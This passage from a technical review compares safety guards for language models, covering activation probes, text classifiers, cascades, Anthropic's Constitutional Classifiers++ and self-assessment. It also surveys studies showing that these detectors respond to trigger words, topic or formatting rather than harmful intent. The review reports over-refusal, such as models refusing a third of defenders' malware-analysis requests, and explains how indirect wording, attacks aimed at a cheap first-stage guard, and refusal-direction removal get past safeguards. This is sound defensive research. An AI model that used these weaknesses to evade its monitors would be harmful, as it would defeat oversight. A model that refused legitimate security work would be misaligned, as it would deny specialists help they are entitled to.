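The harmful half of their test included about 4,000 dangerous questions in altered forms, and some of those forms were not in the training data. Another 2,500 prompts came from people who had attacked an earlier system and obtained a harmful answer. The researchers measured detection only at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, rather than using the ordinary AUROC. They used a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counted as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

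The table gives each method's cost as a share of the cost of running the protected model. Several of these figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

| Method | Cost | Detection compared with trained text guards |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than a guard costing 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between guards costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on an added question | 3% | Between guards costing 2% and 9% |
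| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to a guard costing 25% |

The moving-average probe has the same weights as the mean probe and differs only in how it combines the token scores, yet it matched a text guard that uses at least 20 times as much compute. Adding a question about biological harm after the prompt worked about equally well.

Retraining copies of the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers, instead of only the last, did not clearly help. On data like its training data, the classifier with one retrained layer did worse than fully trained guards that matched it on the final test. The researchers suggest that building on a larger model helps a classifier handle unfamiliar attacks. If so, that would be a reason to reuse the protected model's activations even if doing so saved no computation.

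Two features of the experiment may have favoured the probes. The small text guards could have been better, because they had less training data than a developer would probably give a small model meant for heavy use. The attacks in the test also came from people who were targeting newer Claude models with different guards, and who had no reason to look for prompts that would fool a probe on Claude 3 Sonnet, the model in this study.

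### Passing suspicious prompts to a costlier guard

In a cascade, a cheap guard screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a costlier one. If the cheap guard costs $C_1$ per prompt, the costly guard $C_2$, and the cheap guard passes on a share $f$ of prompts, the average cost is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2.$$

Suppose a moving-average probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the protected model, and a second guard is as large as the protected model. If the probe sends 5% of prompts to the second guard, together they use 0.1% + 5% × 100% = 5.1% as much compute as the protected model, about a twentieth of what the large guard would use to read everything. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade could cut compute by more than a factor of ten without detecting noticeably less. The moving-average probe was the best first stage when the whole system had to use less than 5% as much compute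 as the largest model. When more compute was allowed, one retrained layer was generally best.

The first guard can have many false positives because it passes flagged prompts to a better guard instead of refusing them. As Anthropic explains in its summary of the later Constitutional Classifiers++, users are not frustrated by refusals at this stage. A miss is more serious. If the first guard scores an attack as harmless, the better guard never reads it, so an attacker may only have to fool the first one.

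Adding a weak guard in front of a strong one can improve accuracy, because the weak guard screens out some harmless prompts that the strong one would wrongly flag. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that their cascades were sometimes slightly more accurate than the strong guard alone for this reason, but they warn that the gain on a fixed test set may disappear when attackers target the weak guard.

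Kramár and colleagues' cascade uses two thresholds, accepting the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high and sending only the prompts in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending more prompts than in the best setting made the results worse, and Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Pro at every level of cost. But the error margins overlap for most of these settings, and the researchers chose the best settings using the test data, so the ranking of the cascades is less certain than their low cost.

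### Combining the scores in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic used both kinds of guard in Constitutional Classifiers++, which protects against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues developed it in steps and compared four systems. The table gives the computation each system uses, with the previous generation set to 100, and the share of real traffic it refused.

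| System | Guards | Relative computation | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | Separate text guards for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One text guard for prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Small text guard, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | Probe, then probe and text guard combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

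The final system therefore needs about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. It also had the fewest serious vulnerabilities per attempt when human attackers tested it.

The two-stage cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but a newer, better optimised text guard alone accounted for a factor of three. The cascade's first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. The second stage therefore used 3 × 10% = 0.3 units of computation for every unit in the first, so the first stage accounted for 1 / 1.3, or about 77%, of the total.

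A probe makes this first stage almost free. It also passed on only about 5.5% of traffic, so the second stage had roughly half as much to read. Starting from the two-stage cascade's 27.8, the expected computation is

$$27.8 \times 0.23 \times \frac{5.5}{10} \approx 3.5,$$

which agrees with the table. Most of the last saving comes from replacing the small text guard, and the rest from passing on less traffic.

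Refusal rates fell less than computation did. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues contrast the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers. But their own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused about 140 fewer exchanges per million than the final system. This last comparison is rough because the two systems ran on different traffic. The final system's figure comes from a month in which it scored requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background without blocking them.

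Two published abstracts for this work describe different systems. The preprint's abstract reports a 40-fold saving and a refusal rate of 0.05% for the final system, which includes the probe. The abstract that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published with ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reports a 5.4-fold saving and a refusal rate of 0.036% for the two-stage cascade of text guards. Both abstracts call their system "production-grade".

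In the final system, the probe scores the exchange continuously while Claude writes. If its score crosses a threshold, a text guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the decision depends on a weighted average of both logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{text}}.$$

Averaging several classifiers' scores like this is called ensembling. Suppose the threshold for blocking is 0, the probe's logit is +3 and the text guard's is −2. The weighted average is 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 2 = +0.75, so the system blocks the answer. In an ordinary cascade, the text guard's score alone would have decided the outcome, and the system would have let the answer through.

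### Why a probe and a text guard work well together

Before building the final system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested its parts on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information on these weapons. The training data contained no exchanges from these people. At thresholds that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4% of the time. The probe did better than the cascade's small text guard and almost as well as the text guard based on Haiku 4.5, which takes thousands of times as much computation. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. This matters because the system is meant to leave chemists and biologists alone.

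This was a static test, using attacks that people had already made against other guards. The researchers cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the test did not include the very long inputs that defeated the mean probe for Gemini. They also counted an attack as stopped if the guard flagged it at any point, even if the model had already written something harmful, so the attacks' true success rate may be somewhat higher.

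The probe and the Haiku guard together let through far fewer attacks than either alone. Averaging the two text guards helped only a little. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the test set, which makes the results look slightly too good, but equal weights for the probe and the Haiku guard worked almost as well.

To find out why the probe worked better in combination, the researchers compared how the guards ranked the jailbreak attempts from least to most suspicious. The rankings of the probe and the Haiku guard agreed less than those of the two text guards, which suggests that the probe makes more independent errors. Two guards that each miss 10 of 100 attacks will both miss only one on average if their errors are independent, but the same ten if they have the same weaknesses.

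The two text guards were trained on the same data and built from the same company's models, so their similar mistakes are not surprising. The probe was also trained on that data, but it reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model. A text guard from another developer, trained on different data, might also have complemented the Haiku guard well. The experiment did not include one, so it does not show that activations are the only good source of independent errors.

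The researchers also report that a cascade of the probe and the Haiku guard stopped more attacks than the Haiku guard alone and used a hundredth of the computation. This figure comes from their set of exchanges about weapons. In real traffic, the final system's probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the text guard. If these were of average length, the text guard used about an eighteenth of the computation it would have needed to check all traffic.

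### Asking the model to review its own conversation

Anthropic has since added a design that falls between a probe and a text guard. Its verdict is in words, like that of many text guards, but comes from the protected model, as with a probe. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude reviews each conversation after it has answered. The system adds a short instruction that the user does not see, and Claude writes down whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation.

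The method needs little extra computation because a language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and these are still available when the answer is finished. Claude only has to process the added instruction and write a few more tokens, whereas a separate text guard would have to read the whole conversation. On Anthropic's real traffic, the method adds less than 2% to the computation, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method.

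On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, prompted classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those it considered high priority. The false-positive rate was 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so harm that both overlook does not count as a miss, and harm that only self-assessment catches counts as a false positive.

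A 1% false-positive rate would be too high for automatic refusals, and Anthropic instead uses the flags for later review. 凤凰网 describes a nightly process that groups the flags by customer and sends the safety team accounts with several high-priority flags in one day. One investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

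When used to block answers in real time, self-assessment reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. According to 凤凰网's report, this is because blocking gives attackers immediate feedback, which lets them keep changing a prompt until it works. If attempts are instead flagged in the background, attackers don't learn which ones raised suspicion, but the harmful answer still reaches the user.

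According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trains Claude for the task in two stages. First, a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, applies the full safety rules to many conversations and writes assessments, which Claude learns to reproduce. The training loss covers the assessment but not the conversation before it, so Claude learns to label harmful requests without learning to answer them. Second, reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, improves the format, flags, categories and priority scores.

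What Claude learns this way seems to carry over to new kinds of misuse. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection in the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. The ability also depends on the size of the model. Of the four sizes compared, the smallest detected about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. A probe can also benefit from a larger model's activations, but its training labels determine what it detects.

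A model that has just been talked into giving harmful help may also misjudge that help when asked to review it. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small moderation model may understand less but is isolated from the prompt that persuaded the main model. Self-assessment works only if the request to review the conversation breaks the attacker's influence. Otherwise, the guard fails in the same cases as the model's refusal training, which are the cases it is meant to catch.

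The misuse that other guards had missed is evidence against the strongest version of this objection, but it does not show how often the problem occurs. The detection rate for conversations in which Claude gave harmful help would be the most informative figure, because the overall rate of 78% also includes requests that Claude refused, which are probably easier to flag. Until those cases are separated, it is safer to use self-assessment alongside an independent guard. O’Shei expects companies to do this, and Zhang and colleagues describe the method as an additional layer.

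### What each design demands

The choice also depends on what a developer can access and how often things change. The table separates two kinds of text guard. Some learn a policy from examples, and others, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, are given the policy as text each time they run.

| | Probe | Trained text guard | Text guard given the policy | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model's activations | The conversation | The conversation | The model's weights, for training |
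| New protected model | Retrain the probe and reset its threshold | Keep the guard and check its threshold | Keep the guard | Train the new model to assess |
| New policy | Relabel examples and retrain | Relabel examples and retrain | Rewrite the policy | Probably train the model again |
| Information with a flag | Scores for each token | A score, often a category | Written reasoning | Category, priority and one sentence |
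| Separate from the protected model | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A company that uses another company's model through an online service usually receives only text, so it cannot use a probe unless the provider runs one. It can ask the model to review its own conversations, but it cannot give the model Anthropic's special training. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the company can use all four designs.

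Retraining a probe takes little work once the labelled examples exist. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues needed only about a quarter of the training data they used for their text guards, and more data did not help. Most of the work is running the new model over the examples to produce activations, and the researchers could train several versions of a probe on the same activations at once. But developers must retrain the probe and test its threshold before they release a new model, whereas an existing text guard can protect that model on the day of its release. Self-assessment depends even more closely on the new model, because that model is the assessor.

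When the policy changes, updating a probe takes about as much work as updating a trained text guard, because the probe trains faster but both need the same new labels. A guard that receives the policy as text doesn't need the relabelling. In self-assessment, the main model has learned the rules, so changing them may require further training of the same model that handles every other task.

The fastest way to change a guard is to move its threshold, which requires no training. Anthropic did this when setting up the guards for Claude Fable 5, choosing a wider safety margin than for earlier models and accepting more false positives. But moving a threshold only makes a guard stricter or more lenient overall. It cannot make the guard allow one kind of question and block another that gets the same score.

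When a user appeals against a refusal, a reviewer needs to know what caused it. A probe gives a score at each token, which can show where the score rose but not which rule the exchange may have broken. Because each token's activations also contain information from earlier tokens, the highest-scoring word may not be the one that matters. A guard that reads text can give a category or a written explanation, which is much easier to use. But this is only the model's account of its verdict, and a plausible explanation may leave out what caused the flag.

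Guards can also delay the answer. A small text guard can check a prompt while the main model is processing it, so the user doesn't wait longer for the answer to begin. To check the answer, the guard has to wait for the main model to write each piece of text. A probe can produce its score as part of the main model's computation. A cascade delays only the exchanges that the probe passes on, but the developer then has two guards to maintain and a connection between them that can fail.

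Failures in the system around a guard can matter more than differences in accuracy between guards. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could work as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the complete system as well as each guard. A guard also protects only the traffic that passes through it. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a gap in coverage at Anthropic, which developed Constitutional Classifiers.

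## What a guard responds to: wording, topic or intent

A guard can catch 95% of the attacks in a test for reasons that have little to do with harm. If most of the harmful prompts contain the word "weapon" and few of the harmless ones do, a guard that only detects that word will score well. In practice, it would block a historian's question about weapons and miss harmful prompts that avoid the word. Researchers find out what a score depends on by changing one feature of a prompt at a time, or by checking whether a much simpler program can do equally well.

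### Four features that can raise a score

Suppose a company finds malware on one of its servers and hires a specialist to investigate. The specialist gives a language model the code and asks how it spreads, so that the company can remove it. Someone else gives the model the same code and asks for help adapting it to attack another company. A guard should pass the specialist's request and flag the attacker's.

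The specialist's and the attacker's requests share a topic and contain trigger words such as "malware", but the specialist asks for an analysis and the attacker asks for a working weapon. Their purposes also differ, and only the specialist has the owner's permission. A guard that responds to trigger words or topic will treat the two requests alike, while one that responds to the requested action can separate them. But if the attacker asks only how the code spreads and does the rest alone, the two requests could be word for word the same.

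No guard that reads only the conversation can separate identical requests. A probe can't do it either, because the model computes its activations from the text, and the same text produces the same activations. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, expresses this as

$$H = h(T, I, C),$$

where the correct label $H$ depends on the text $T$, the intent $I$ and the context $C$, which includes the user's role and authorization. A guard receives $T$, and learns about $I$ and $C$ only what the text reveals. Schwarz suggests that systems use authenticated evidence of authorization alongside the guard's score. Anthropic's decision to offer Claude Mythos 5 to vetted cyberdefenders works in a similar way, since it settles who the users are before any conversation begins.

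Users can state their authorization in the prompt, but anyone can type the same words. Such statements may also make refusal more likely. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a cyber-defence competition in which students protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the mention of authorization, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The models refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, although all of these came from defenders.

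Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts the models would refuse. Predictions based on trigger words and claims of authorization were barely better than guessing (AUROC 0.57), while those based on numerical summaries of the whole prompt's meaning reached 0.83. So the models seem to have responded more to the general subject than to single words. The study measured refusals by three models from 2024, not verdicts by guards, and newer systems may behave differently.

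### Probes that learn the form of a question

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect malicious prompts to Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. On unseen examples from the datasets used in training, the probes were more than 98% accurate. On other datasets, they missed most harmful prompts. One probe for Llama 3.1 8B was 99.5% accurate in the first test but caught only 29% of the prompts in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench, two public collections of harmful requests.

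The researchers then built a text-only baseline, a simple classifier that counted single words and short word sequences and did not use the protected model. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. A high score on these datasets is therefore no evidence that a probe does anything more sophisticated than count words, though this doesn't prove that the probes were counting words.

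A more direct test used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous parts of harmful questions while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probe for Llama 3.1 8B classified 79% of the harmless versions of AdvBench prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the sentence patterns of these versions, the probe classified 96% of them correctly. The probe had apparently learned to identify harmful prompts by the form they shared in its training data.

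Trigger words also affected the probes. On XSTest, a public set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as questions about killing a Python process, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of prompts. Reading a different layer or using a small neural network did not fix this.

Wang and colleagues argue that the protected models can recognise harm, because the models classified 96.5% to 100% of prompts correctly when asked directly. This shows that the models can classify prompts from several datasets without training on any of them, which the probes could not do. However, the test used the original datasets, not the versions with harmless content, so it doesn't show that the models would have avoided the probes' mistakes.

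A probe that reads the answer instead of the prompt might also learn phrases that usually come before harm. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported evidence of this in June, but Mitra announced in November that errors in the evaluation code left its experimental results unsupported.

### Ranking pairs correctly without a usable threshold

XSTest contains harmless prompts with alarming words, but a specialist's request shares more than a few words with an attack. To test such cases, Schwarz used pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, on the same topic and in a similar form. A language model drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them. The main set had 70 pairs.

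Schwarz trained mean-difference probes for five models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless everyday instructions. The probes had AUROCs between 0.996 and 0.999 on a broad test of AdvBench and XSTest prompts. Schwarz then applied them to the pairs, setting each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate sample of AdvBench prompts.

| Protected model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
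|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The probes usually gave the harmful request the higher score within a pair, and yet they blocked most of the harmless ones. A small invented example shows how this can happen:

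| Topic | Score of harmful request | Score of harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 10 | 8 |
| Phishing | 6 | 4 |
| Lock-picking | 3 | 1 |

The harmful request scores higher in every pair, but a guard evaluates each request separately, using the same threshold for every topic. A threshold of 2 catches all three harmful requests but also blocks two of the three harmless ones. A threshold of 9 blocks no harmless requests but catches only the malware attack. No threshold works well because the topic affects these scores more than the action does. AUROC partly reflects this because it compares each harmful request with all the harmless ones. The harmful request scores higher in six of the nine comparisons, giving an AUROC of 0.67.

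WildGuard's detection was weak despite its high AUROC, and *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A deployed classifier with 9 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

To check whether the thresholds were the only problem, Schwarz chose new ones using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still between 23% and 33%. Other kinds of probe trained on the same 200 requests blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

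Two text-only baselines, based on counts of words and of short character sequences, did even worse on the pairs. Their AUROC fell from 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test to 0.535 and 0.567, hardly better than guessing. The activation probes must therefore have picked up something beyond the vocabulary of the training requests, though not enough to be useful as guards.

The probes failed in this way even though their false-positive rate on XSTest was at most 1.2%, far below the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues found on XSTest with other probes. So a probe can avoid false alarms caused by trigger words and still fail to separate two requests on the same topic.

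### What better training data can recover

The activations did contain information that separated the pairs. Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs for three of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and they reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. Probes trained on the 70 pairs also reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two other collections, of 120 and 217 pairs.

A classifier trained on the pairs' word counts reached an AUROC of 0.955, which makes this recovery less impressive. The harmful and harmless requests evidently still differed in vocabulary, even though Schwarz had matched their topics. A probe could have learned these differences instead of a general distinction between, say, analysing malware and deploying it.

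Besides training on the pairs themselves, Schwarz also improved results by fitting probes on about 3,000 requests in 43 categories, using methods that correct for how activations vary within each class. With thresholds chosen on separate data, these probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other collections, they caught 56% to 91%. That is a large improvement, but a guard that blocks one in seven legitimate requests on a sensitive topic would still frustrate specialists.

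The experiment therefore shows that a probe trained on a crude contrast between harmful requests and everyday instructions can fail badly, but it doesn't show that all probes must. Developers of production guards use richer data, such as the permitted chemistry questions in Anthropic's constitution.

The pairs are synthetic and in English, and no second person labelled them. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels but rated only 72% of the pairs as similar in form. Two of the five models had been altered to change their refusal behaviour. The rate of false alarms on the pairs does not indicate the rate in ordinary traffic, where few harmless requests resemble an attack so closely.

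### Detectors that ignore the rule

Many organisations want a guard to enforce their own rules, and an action that breaks one organisation's rules can comply with another's. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* tested whether probes and text guards use the rule they receive. Suppose a company keeps personal data for 400 days when the rule requires deletion within 90. A detector that flags this case should change its verdict if the limit is raised to 500 days.

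The researchers built a probe for Llama 3.2 1B and tested it on cases from 20 areas of regulation and company policy. They first removed a field that stated the outcome, such as a fine, because it revealed the label. The probe's average AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule, 0.955 with no rule and 0.955 with a rule from a different area. With the rule but no description of the case, the average fell to 0.563. The probe was responding to signs of wrongdoing in the description, whatever the rule said.

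Word counts, a text-only baseline, also did well, reaching 0.896. More surprisingly, a direction in the model's activations that separates positive from negative film reviews reached 0.914, probably because descriptions of violations tend to sound negative. In another test, the researchers combined data from regulation and safety moderation and tested on one held-out dataset at a time. The probe and the word counts both averaged an AUROC of 0.728. The word counts were much worse on the regulatory cases and better on several other datasets, so the tie does not mean that the two methods detected the same thing.

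To remove such shortcuts, the researchers wrote 200 sets of two rules and two cases, in which each case broke one rule and complied with the other. Neither the rule nor the case alone indicated the label, and predicting the label from word counts scored exactly 0.5.

| Detector | AUROC on crossed rules and cases |
|---|---|
| Existing probe | 0.50–0.54 |
| Best probe retrained on this data | 0.67 |
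| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 |
| Latent Policy Guard, given the rule | 0.54 |
| Language model answering immediately | 0.51 |
| Same language model reasoning step by step | 0.85 |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard enforce fixed lists of categories, so their results are unsurprising. Latent Policy Guard's failure is more serious because its developers designed it to follow a supplied policy. In a separate test, it identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, but it changed only 7% of its verdicts when the researchers replaced that clause with one that allowed the behaviour. A guard can therefore cite the right rule without using it to reach the verdict.

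Step-by-step reasoning helped a great deal, though the researchers tested it on only 40 of the 200 sets and with one prompt. A guard that reasons about the policy in writing, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, may therefore respond better to a changed rule than one that answers immediately, but the audit did not test gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Detecting the conversation instead of the attack

Some shortcuts don't depend on wording. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied agents, which are language models that use tools to read email or change files. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user may be innocent, but developers train probes to detect both attacks in much the same way.

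In the usual test, a probe must distinguish moments when the agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked conversations. Kale and Vishwanath built a baseline from seven numbers, such as the count of messages so far and the length of the latest tool output. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using any of the words in the conversation. In the simulated tasks, injections came at predictable points and made the text longer, so a probe could pass the test by detecting those patterns.

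The researchers then used two kinds of matched control. A clean twin is the same moment of the same task without the injection, and a look-alike is a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also tested ordinary instructions to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, which were not in any probe's training data. The results are medians over six open models, for applications that appeared in training.

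| Probe and training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe, standard data | 80% | 98% | 90% | 79% |
| Logistic probe, standard data | 59% | 95% | 81% | 91% |
| Logistic probe, matched controls added | 17% | 11% | 33% | 95% |

Each control mainly removed the shortcut it targeted. When only clean twins were added to the training data, the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. When only look-alikes were added, it still flagged 37% of clean twins.

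The table counts false alarms at the probe's default threshold, a probability of 50%. For the attacks, the researchers used a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs. At that threshold, the standard probe flagged 22% of look-alikes and the probe with matched controls flagged 2%. A strict threshold can therefore hide much of the effect of a shortcut that the probe still relies on. Changing the classifier produced most of the gain in attacks caught, while the matched data mainly reduced false alarms.

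In new applications, training with matched controls still reduced false alarms but didn't always improve detection. With thresholds set on the new application's own traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks and the probe trained with matched controls caught 74%. With thresholds carried over from the old applications, the standard probe caught 80% and the matched one 82%.

A simple text classifier had the same weakness and improved with the same data. It flagged 81% of look-alikes when trained on the standard examples and 4% when trained with matched controls. It separated attacks from clean twins at least as well as the probe did, but its threshold didn't carry over well to new applications. There, it caught only 38% of successful attacks with the old threshold, compared with 87% after the researchers reset the threshold on the new traffic. This is a good reason to prefer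 the probe if a developer can't collect that traffic first.

### Weaknesses that text guards share

Full text guards also respond to trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* tested several on harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of prompt injections. The false-positive rate of Granite, IBM's guard, rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. Qwen3Guard's rose from 0% to 3.5%, while ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) deleted only the trigger words from harmless prompts that guards had rejected. Rejections fell sharply, so the words had caused many of them.

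The opposite problem is harmful intent without alarming language. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect versions. People and language models checked that the intent stayed the same across versions. Each guard had a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Guard | Reads | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 94% | 15% |
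| Qwen3Guard | Text | 99% | 40% |
| WildGuard | Text | 99% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 76% | 59% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 94% | 43% |
| Attention probe | Activations | 99% | 45% |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 87% | 44% |

Latent Guard compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. On indirect requests, Latent Guard and the two probes did about as well as Qwen3Guard and worse than the best text guards. Karne graded the protected model's answers against the original requests, and most of the answers the model gave only to softer wording were harmful. This suggests that a guard isn't right to pass an indirect request just because it seems milder.

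Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's activations without changing the text. Among indirect requests that the protected model answered, adding the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect wording raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%. A difference calculated only from harmless requests worked nearly as well, so Qwen3Guard treats blunt wording itself as a sign of harm.

Because both kinds of guard have this weakness, combining them may help less than expected. Karne tested pairs of guards that flagged a request when either guard did, and no pair beat the best single guard at the same false-positive rate. For each of three models, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) also found hundreds of persuasively worded harmful requests that the model answered and that both Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 let through. But Anthropic's probe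 and text guard did complement each other on weapons requests, so the benefit of combining guards probably depends on the attacks and on how developers trained the guards.

Different controls expose different weaknesses. The last column gives the detectors in which researchers have found each one.

| Control | Weakness it can expose | Found in |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts with alarming words | Response to trigger words | Probes and text guards |
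| Harmless content in the form of an attack | Response to sentence patterns or formatting | Probes and a simple text classifier |
| Matched pairs on one topic | Response to topic instead of action | Probes and word counts |
| The same case under a different rule | Failure to use the policy | Probes and text guards |
| The same request in blunt and indirect wording | Response to explicitness | Probes and text guards |

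A text-only baseline shows whether a test is too easy, so a developer should run one before treating a high score as evidence that a guard recognises intent.

Developers can train guards on the same controls. *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that keep the topic and, where possible, the vocabulary. Its training pool contains 155,769 of these harmless requests. The pairs teach a guard not to rely on alarming words, but they don't by themselves teach it that an indirect request can be as harmful as a blunt one.

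Karne trained Qwen3Guard on blunt, direct and indirect versions of harmful requests. The guard then caught 98% of the harmful requests that the protected model answered, up from 24%, but it also flagged more harmless text. Adding harmless requests in all three kinds of wording removed the false alarms on indirect phrasing. When Karne instead added harmless prompts that only look dangerous, the guard learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign that a request was harmless, which undid the improvement on other test sets. The final version, trained on harmful and harmless requests with matched wordings, caught 89%.

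## Recognising a request as harmful and answering it anyway

A jailbreak can succeed because the model does not recognise a request as harmful, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. A probe that reads the request can help only in the second case.

Earlier research had found a direction in activations that controls refusal. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it stops the model from refusing harmful ones. Researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 and found two signals, one that tracks whether the model registers a request as harmful and another that drives it to refuse.

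### Where each signal appears in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues noticed that refusals depend heavily on the formatting tokens that chat software adds after the user's request, so they compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last formatting token. The model has access to the complete request at both positions.

In most cases harm and refusal go together, so a pattern that separates refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones could reflect either. The informative cases are harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. The researchers collected both kinds, using only direct requests without jailbreaks, and checked which of the two ordinary groups each one resembled. One of their measures was a difference of cosine similarities,

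$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}),$$

where $h$ is the activation vector and each $\mu$ represents one of the ordinary groups. A positive score means that the request is closer to the refused harmful ones.

At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model later answered were closer to the harmful group, and harmless requests that it later refused were closer to the harmless group. At the last token of the prompt, requests instead grouped by whether the model would answer them. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the request sorted both kinds of unusual case by harm in all three models.

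Harmfulness readings at this position can also depend on which token ends the request, as they did in 71 of the 75 training runs examined in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). After the researchers corrected for this, models trained on the same kind of data still tended to agree on which requests scored high, with an average correlation of 0.74 across 21 training recipes. The signal therefore reflects more than the final token, but a developer who reads it at this position should make sure that harmful and harmless training examples end in similar ways.

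### Shifting one signal at a time

Grouping alone does not rule out that, by the end of the prompt, the model had mistaken the harmful requests it then answered for harmless ones. In that case, their activations at that position would resemble those of harmless requests even if the position also represented harm rather than refusal.

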